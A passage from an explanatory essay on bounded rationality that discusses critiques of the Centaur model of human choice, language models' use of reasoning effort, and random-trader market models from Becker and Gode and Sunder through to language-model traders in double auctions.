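Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns and doesn't understand instructions. The first two results are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a record of each round often makes the task obvious. The false instruction also conflicts with the record, which shows a person who frequently doesn't answer "J", so a good forecaster should ignore it. The third result is more damaging, though it also counts against the specialised models. But Centaur predicted significantly worse after every change, so it wasn't completely ignoring the rest of the text.

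*Centaur: A model without a theory* makes the broader complaint that nobody had put Centaur through severe tests, which are tests a wrong model would probably fail. A good average score over millions of choices doesn't show whether a model reproduces the particular effects psychologists use to choose between theories. The critics also report that Centaur behaves in wildly implausible ways when given absurd instructions or simple changes to an experiment, because it lacks basic human limits. According to a news story in Science (2025), other psychologists complained that it could recall far too many digits and respond faster than any person.

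The most serious objection to Centaur as a theory of bounded rationality is that it lacks human memory limits. Da Pelo and colleagues cite a limit of three or four items that people can hold in mind at once, and those items fade unless people keep attending to them. Centaur can use any part of a text of about 32,000 word fragments. It learned to imitate many of the errors that a small memory causes, but because its own memory isn't small, there is no reason to expect it to make similar errors in a new task.

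### How special is Centaur's score?

Da Pelo and colleagues also tried to match Centaur on the two-step task without training a model on human choices. They gave five ordinary language models, including versions of GPT and Gemini, access to a file about the task's rewards. These models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, where lower is better, close to Centaur's 0.51 and ahead of the specialised model's 0.61. The researchers conclude that such scores are not evidence of human-like thinking.

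This is weak evidence against Centaur. The comparison used some of the leading general language models of the time, not simple rules, so it can't show that the task is easy to predict. It covered only 300 decisions, and the researchers had to estimate each probability from 150 answers, whereas Centaur's score comes directly from its probabilities. When they removed the rewards for the current round from the file, two of the models did worse, scoring 0.67 and 0.69, about as good as tossing a coin. The close match therefore depended on information that a participant would not have had before choosing.

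Their other argument doesn't depend on these scores. They list what a leading theory of the two-step task requires: learning gradually from each reward, working out where each rocket is likely to go, remembering the first choice until the outcome, and having a limited memory. They think Centaur's design only meets the requirement to remember the first choice, since its weights stay fixed during the task and it has no separate component for planning. But they judged Centaur from its design alone, and a large network might plan in a way nobody has yet found by looking inside it.

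### Replies and successors

Binz and colleagues expected some hostility, and their paper ends by recalling an old warning that specialists would attack any unified model like killer bees. They also say the next step is to turn Centaur into a unified theory, which partly concedes the point about explanation. Binz advised Namazova's group on how to use and evaluate the model.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) addresses some of the gaps in the data by introducing Psych-201, which has 25.9 million responses from 208,000 people. It includes children and people from more cultures, along with details such as participants' age and nationality. The claim in the paper's title fits an earlier result from the Centaur preprint, in which versions of Llama that other developers had trained to follow instructions or to reason predicted people's behavior no better than the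 original.

Another weakness is that Psych-101 doesn't link the same person's behaviour across experiments, so Centaur can't learn whether somebody who explores a lot in slot-machine tasks also behaves unusually in other tasks. For *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected 261,551 decisions from 591 people, each of whom did several of 12 tasks, and trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their behaviour in another. It predicted new people's choices better than Centaur did, both within and across tasks.

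A third line of work replaces black-box models with readable ones. In a system called GeCCo, a language model writes short models of behaviour as computer code. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), a review, reports that these programs matched or exceeded both Centaur and the best models written by people. If that holds across many tasks, researchers may not have to choose between accuracy and readability.

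### A ceiling, a source of ideas or an explanation?

An accurate black box shows that people's choices are at least as predictable as its score. This isn't a true upper limit, as Cross-Centaur's better results confirm, but it can serve as the best possible error when researchers calculate a theory's completeness. The result then depends heavily on what the black box knows. For the online gambles, with a coin toss as the baseline, prospect theory's completeness is

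(0.693 − 0.656) / (0.693 − 0.427) = 14%

But if Centaur has to predict each choice separately, it does no better than the specialised model, and prospect theory's completeness rises to about 100%. The low figure shows that prospect theory leaves out habit and differences between people, not that it is wrong about how people value a gamble they have never seen.

Centaur has also been a useful source of hypotheses, at least in the product ratings example, though people still had to look at the ten choices, spot the pattern and write the formula.

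*AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, an announcement from Binz's institute, Helmholtz Munich, goes further and describes Centaur as combining transparent explanation with reliable prediction. Centaur itself is not transparent, unlike the formula for product ratings. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) praises Psych-101 for bringing so many experiments into one format, but observes that with this method psychologists no longer design the model themselves. Designing a model includes deciding which limits people have and how they deal with them, and those decisions make up most of a theory of bounded rationality.

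Suppose an experimenter halves the time people have for each choice. A drift-diffusion model predicts more errors because people collect less evidence. A rational inattention model also predicts more errors if the modeller assumes that time pressure makes information harder to process. Centaur will produce a prediction too if the text describing the experiment mentions the time limit, but nobody can trace that prediction to the shorter time or tell in advance whether to trust it.

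Centaur is awkward for economists who, like Gul and Pesendorfer, accept only choices as evidence. By that standard, its opaque steps are no objection, and its accuracy should count heavily in its favour. These economists can still prefer expected utility because it is more restrictive, but then they are judging theories by more than how well they predict the choices already on record.

### Do language models ration their own thinking?

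Language models also work with limited computation, so researchers can study them as bounded reasoners in their own right. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) tested four older open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. The task resembles working out which two of several switches control a light. The model is given the rule connecting the two switches to the light, and a record of which switches were on and whether the light came on.

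A model can test each pair of switches against the whole record, or eliminate pairs as it goes through the record. With 4 switches there are 6 pairs to test, but with 16 there are 120. Suppose that 8 of the 16 are on and the light comes on. If the rule is that both switches in the pair must be on, only 28 pairs remain. If exactly one must be on (an XOR rule), 64 pairs remain, so elimination is slower.

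The models mostly tested pairs one by one when there were few switches, and used elimination more often as the number grew. They used elimination less for XOR rules, and the Qwen models hardly used it there. They wrote longer answers when there were more switches or records. The two models trained specifically to reason stayed almost perfectly accurate, while the others did worse on XOR rules with many switches. When the researchers made a model answer without writing out any reasoning, its accuracy soon collapsed.

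Hu and colleagues see this as strong evidence that resource rationality can emerge without any reward for saving effort. The change of strategy does suggest that the models adapt to the problem, but the longer answers are weak evidence, because a program that checked every pair would also produce more text when there were more pairs, without assessing whether the extra work was worthwhile. Unlike Callaway's group with the spider's web, the researchers did not set a penalty for computation or calculate the best strategy. A better test would penalize the model for each word and check whether it stops sooner as the penalty rises. The evidence on strategies is also approximate, because another language model classified them and agreed with human judges in 86% of a sample. The number of switches and records explained only a modest part of the variation.

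Even if language models ration their thinking well, they have different resources to ration than people do. Hu and colleagues argue that elimination is demanding because it requires keeping many possibilities in memory. That is true of somebody working in their head, but a language model can reread everything it has written. It has more trouble when it can't write, because it has only a fixed amount of computation for each word of its answer. Its speed depends largely on hardware. In the Centaur preprint, simulating one session of the two-step task took about 30 minutes, compared with 20 for a person, and a faster computer would shorten this without making any of the choices easier. If people use a shortcut because they can hold only a few things in mind, there is no reason to expect a machine to use it unless it has learned to by copying them.

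## Markets of traders who choose at random: does individual thinking matter?

Economists build classical models mainly to predict prices and quantities, which depend on thousands of people. When a government taxes sugar, for example, economists want to predict how much less of it the country will buy, and they seldom need to know what any one shopper was thinking. An economist can therefore accept everything psychologists have found about how individuals make decisions and still doubt that it matters for economics.

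Harrison and Ross defended a similar position, on the condition that people's errors shrink with experience and don't all go in the same direction. An earlier model, published by the American economist Gary Becker in 1962, did not require this condition. Its shoppers learn nothing and choose at random, but on average they still buy less of a good when its price rises.

### Buying onions at random

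Suppose many shoppers each have $10 to spend on onions and potatoes. They spend it all but split it at random, with every split equally likely, so on average half the money goes on onions. Potatoes always cost $1 a kilo.

| Budget | Price of onions | Most onions a shopper could buy | Average onions | Average potatoes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 | $1 | 10 kg | 5 kg | 5 kg |
| $10 | $2 | 5 kg | 2.5 kg | 5 kg |
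| $15 | $2 | 7.5 kg | 3.75 kg | 7.5 kg |

In the last row, each shopper has an extra $5, enough to buy the old average basket at the new prices. They still buy fewer onions than at first, so onion purchases don't fall only because the price rise made shoppers poorer. About a quarter of the shoppers in the second row would, by chance, buy more onions than they did in the first, but the average of a large group is predictable.

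A rational shopper who always preferred to spend half her budget on onions would buy exactly these average amounts, so total sales can't show which kind of shopper produced them. Becker himself concludes, in a passage quoted in Murray's *Gary Becker's irrational agents still find an equilibrium* (2024), that the evidence that households behave as if they were rational is equally good evidence that they behave as if they were irrational. The blog post *Gary Becker's emergent rational agents* (2015) quotes him on impulsive households, which may pick any basket they can afford, including those that leave money unspent. On average they buy a third of the maximum instead of half, so their onion purchases fall from 3.3 kilos to 1.7.

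Becker meant to defend the usual theory, but another blog post, *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), uses his argument to challenge it. If economists can derive the demand curve without assuming that people maximise utility, its shape is no reason to keep the assumption. Economists also use demand curves to estimate how much people gain from a purchase or lose from a tax. This works only if someone who pays $2 for onions values them at $2 or more, and a random shopper may not. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* also finds this defence of rational choice weak in several ways.

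The argument also predicts little beyond the direction of the change. Becker's shoppers would buy half as much of anything whose price doubled, whether chocolate or insulin. They also take prices as given. Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, reports that the economist Israel Kirzner objected to this at the time, arguing that Becker had not really removed rationality from the theory.

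### One line of code

Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder let random traders set the prices too. They used a double auction, in which buyers call out bids, sellers call out asking prices, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an ask. Most large stock exchanges work roughly this way. The economist Vernon Smith had shown in 1962 that people in such an auction soon trade near the equilibrium price, at which buyers want exactly as many units as sellers offer, even though none of them knows that price.

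In *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, Sunder (2022) recalls that the experiment grew out of a course on program trading that he taught after the 1987 stock market crash. His students wrote trading programs and wanted to compete against one of his. He and Gode wrote a strategy in one line of code and filled a market with 12 copies of it, six as buyers and six as sellers.

1. Each buyer has a private value for each unit, and each seller has a private cost.
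2. The computer picks a trader at random. A seller asks any price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bids anything from zero up to its value, with all prices equally likely.
3. When a bid and an ask cross, the two trade at whichever price came first. All other offers lapse, and the process starts again.

The limits in the second step ensure that nobody trades at a loss. For comparison, business students traded in the same market, as did other random programs that could name any price up to $200. *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) measured efficiency, the share of the greatest possible gains from trade that the traders achieve. The figures below come from a review, *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012).

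| Traders | Efficiency |
| --- | --- |
| Business students | about 99% |
| Random programs that can't trade at a loss | about 99% |
| Random programs without that rule | about 90% |

In one of these markets, the equilibrium price was between $82 and $86. Prices among the students quickly settled in the low eighties. Prices among the programs that couldn't trade at a loss varied more but also ended up close to equilibrium. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that could explain the programs' result, and found many bugs, but none that changed it.

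### Why random bids waste so little

A market loses some of the potential gains from trade when an item goes to someone other than the person who values it most. Suppose a seller has one item that costs nothing to supply. Ann values it at $8 and Ben at $4, each bids a random amount between zero and their own value, and the higher bid wins. Ben wins a quarter of the time, which wastes $4, so the average loss is $1. If Ben values the item at $7, he wins 44% of the time, but each win wastes only $1. If he values it at $1, each win wastes $7, but he wins only 6% of the time. The average loss in both cases is about 44 cents.

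In general, if Ben's value is v, the average loss is

(v/16) × (8 − v)

which is never more than $1, or an eighth of the possible gain. With an unlimited number of rivals like Ben, the highest of their bids will be almost exactly v. They then win with probability v/8, and the loss can reach $2, so efficiency is at least 75%. Sunder gives the same minimum, and reports that it rises to 81% when sellers also name prices and the market collects everyone's offers before matching them. Nobody in the market is balancing the chance of a mistake against its cost. That balance comes from the rule that the highest bid wins.

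This result means that a classical prediction may be right even where psychologists have refuted the classical account of the individual. Sunder sees no conflict between equilibrium theory and the evidence that people often fail to maximise. But the result also means that equilibrium in a market is poor evidence that its traders are rational. Economists could not have learned this from equilibrium theory alone, because the theory leaves out how traders arrive at their prices. To find it, Gode and Sunder had to write a program that specified every bid.

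The result also depends on the details of the auction. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reproduces the result but finds that it relies on a previously unnoticed assumption about the trading rules. According to Sunder, efficiency falls when several markets are linked and traders hold stocks of goods between the markets.

### Efficient trades at the wrong price

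An efficient market need not trade at the price theory predicts. Suppose six buyers would each pay up to $150, and ten sellers each have a cost of $50. Four sellers will be left without a buyer, so in theory the sellers undercut one another until the price falls to $50. Now suppose the traders are programs that choose at random, with bids between $0 and $150 and asks between $50 and $200. When one such bid and ask cross, the average price is $100. Having more sellers lowers this somewhat, but the programs never learn to undercut each other. The market is still perfectly efficient if all six buyers trade, because each trade creates gains of $100 whatever the price.

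Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that random traders' average prices can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are not mirror images. They concluded that prices in Gode and Sunder's experiments had converged because of the particular markets used. They then wrote slightly more sophisticated programs, called ZIP (zero-intelligence-plus) traders, which have a target profit margin and adjust it after each offer or trade. In a simple version, a seller asking $100 who sees that $70 would be competitive might move 30% of the way, to $91. Markets of ZIP traders matched human data much better than markets of random traders did. So random bidding within limits can be enough for efficiency, but reaching equilibrium prices in a wider range of markets takes some learning.

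ZIP traders have also outperformed human traders in auctions that mixed the two, as Cliff notes in *ZIP60*. In *Speed traps*, Peng, Shachat and colleagues (2020) found the same in markets with equal numbers of each, but they warn that programs built for speed have difficulty in other kinds of market.

Random traders also account for some behaviour that equilibrium theory doesn't predict. In theory, a price ceiling of $120 should make no difference when the equilibrium price is $100, but such ceilings do affect laboratory markets. In *Double Auction Dynamics*, Gode and Sunder (2003) found that programs trading at random reproduced many of these effects, and Ladley puts the number at five out of seven. A ceiling changes the early trades by ruling out the high prices that random sellers would otherwise ask. A ceiling imposed after the market has settled doesn't affect human traders' prices,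 presumably because they have already learned what to expect.

### Random orders on the London Stock Exchange

A laboratory auction with a dozen traders is much simpler than a stock exchange. Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2003), in *The Predictive Power of Zero Intelligence in Financial Markets*, tested a random model on 11 London shares over 434 trading days, with about six million orders and cancellations. In the model, impatient traders buy or sell at once at the best available price. Patient traders post offers at random prices and wait, and some of these offers are later cancelled at random. The model predicts the average spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, as

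spread = (μ/α) × f(σδ/μ)

where μ is the rate of impatient orders, α the rate of patient ones at each price, δ the rate of cancellation and σ the typical order size. The function f rises slowly. If patient orders arrive twice as fast and nothing else changes, the spread halves.

Farmer and colleagues measured these rates for each share and put them into the formula, which they had derived before looking at the data. The formula explained 96% of the differences in average spread between the shares. A similar formula explained 76% of the differences in how quickly prices wandered. These figures are impressive for a model whose traders have no strategy, though the study compared only 11 shares.

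But the model takes the rates as given, and the traders' reasoning may determine them. A frightened trader is more likely to sell at once than to post an offer and wait. Farmer and colleagues acknowledge that explaining the flow of orders is the harder half of the problem, and they don't claim that traders are unintelligent. The model also makes prices reverse direction too often. Mike and Farmer (2007), in *An empirical behavioral model of liquidity and volatility*, add that it gets the absolute size of the spread wrong and produces too few extreme price changes.

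Mike and Farmer replaced the random orders with patterns they had observed in the trading of one share, AstraZeneca. For example, buy orders tend to follow buy orders, and this tendency lasts for weeks. The new model predicted the size and distribution of spreads and price changes well for other shares with low volatility and small minimum price steps, but badly for the rest. Details of how people trade therefore affect some features of prices, although Mike and Farmer leave open whether those trading habits are rational.

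### When individual errors reach the price

Limits on individual reasoning are more likely to affect prices when a good's value depends on what others will pay for it later. Laboratory asset markets are a well-studied example. Suppose a share pays $1 on average after each of ten rounds, and the experimenter then buys it back for $2. The share is worth $12 at the start and $3 in the last round. By backward induction, nobody should pay more than $3 in the last round, so nobody should pay more than $4 in the round before, and so on. Yet in many such experiments, as Ladley describes, prices rise well above the share's value and then crash.

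A rule against trading at a loss doesn't stop traders from paying more than a share is worth. Becker's shoppers can't spend money they don't have, and Gode and Sunder's buyers know what each unit is worth to them. But someone who pays $15 for a share worth $10 still profits if another person buys it for $16. Even a rational trader might pay $15 if she expected others to be less careful.

The economists John Duffy and Utku Ünver reproduced these bubbles with simulated traders that acted almost at random. The traders based each offer partly on an earlier price and became less likely to buy as the experiment went on. The model shows that a bubble requires little strategy, but not that people trade this way. Duffy and Ünver fitted it to experimental data, and their assumption that buying declines helps produce the crash.

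### Language models as traders

Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, found that language models didn't trade like people in an experimental asset market. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, tested language models in Smith's simpler auction, with 11 buyers and 11 sellers. In equilibrium, six units trade each round at $2. They ran the auction ten times with each of three models from early 2026, which newer models have since replaced.

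| Traders | Trades, first and last round | Typical distance from $2, first and last round | Efficiency, first and last round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.6, 3.5 | 20%, 16% | 47%, 67% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5, 6.2 | 28%, 12% | 79%, 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4, 4.1 | 25%, 28% | 83%, 72% |
| Smith's human traders | 5, 6 | 12%, 4% | not reported |

The smallest model did best. GPT-5.4's main problem was failing to close deals. Its buyers and sellers usually improved on the best offer by one cent at a time and waited for the gap between bids and asks to disappear. Closing a $1 gap this way takes about 100 turns, and a round had only 300 turns for all its trades. Gemini's traders accepted a gap of about 50 cents on average.

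The comparison with people is rough, because Smith's traders didn't have this limit on turns. Struski and colleagues accept that a longer round might have produced more trades. They also told the models to maximise profit without saying how to weigh a better price against the risk of not trading.

Even so, the results count against Gode and Sunder's broader conclusion that a double auction's efficiency is largely independent of its traders' motivation and intelligence. The language models also had instructions never to trade at a loss, but they missed many profitable trades. Random traders have an advantage here because they often make large jumps in price, so their bids and asks soon cross, whereas if every trader uses the same stubborn strategy, its effects don't cancel out.

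Economists who use language models in place of people in simulated markets therefore need to check them against human data first. Struski and colleagues also suggest that high prices and one-cent undercutting, which other researchers have treated as signs of collusion between pricing programs, may not be reliable evidence of it. These models undercut each other by a cent at a time in an ordinary auction, and prices in some of their markets stayed above equilibrium.
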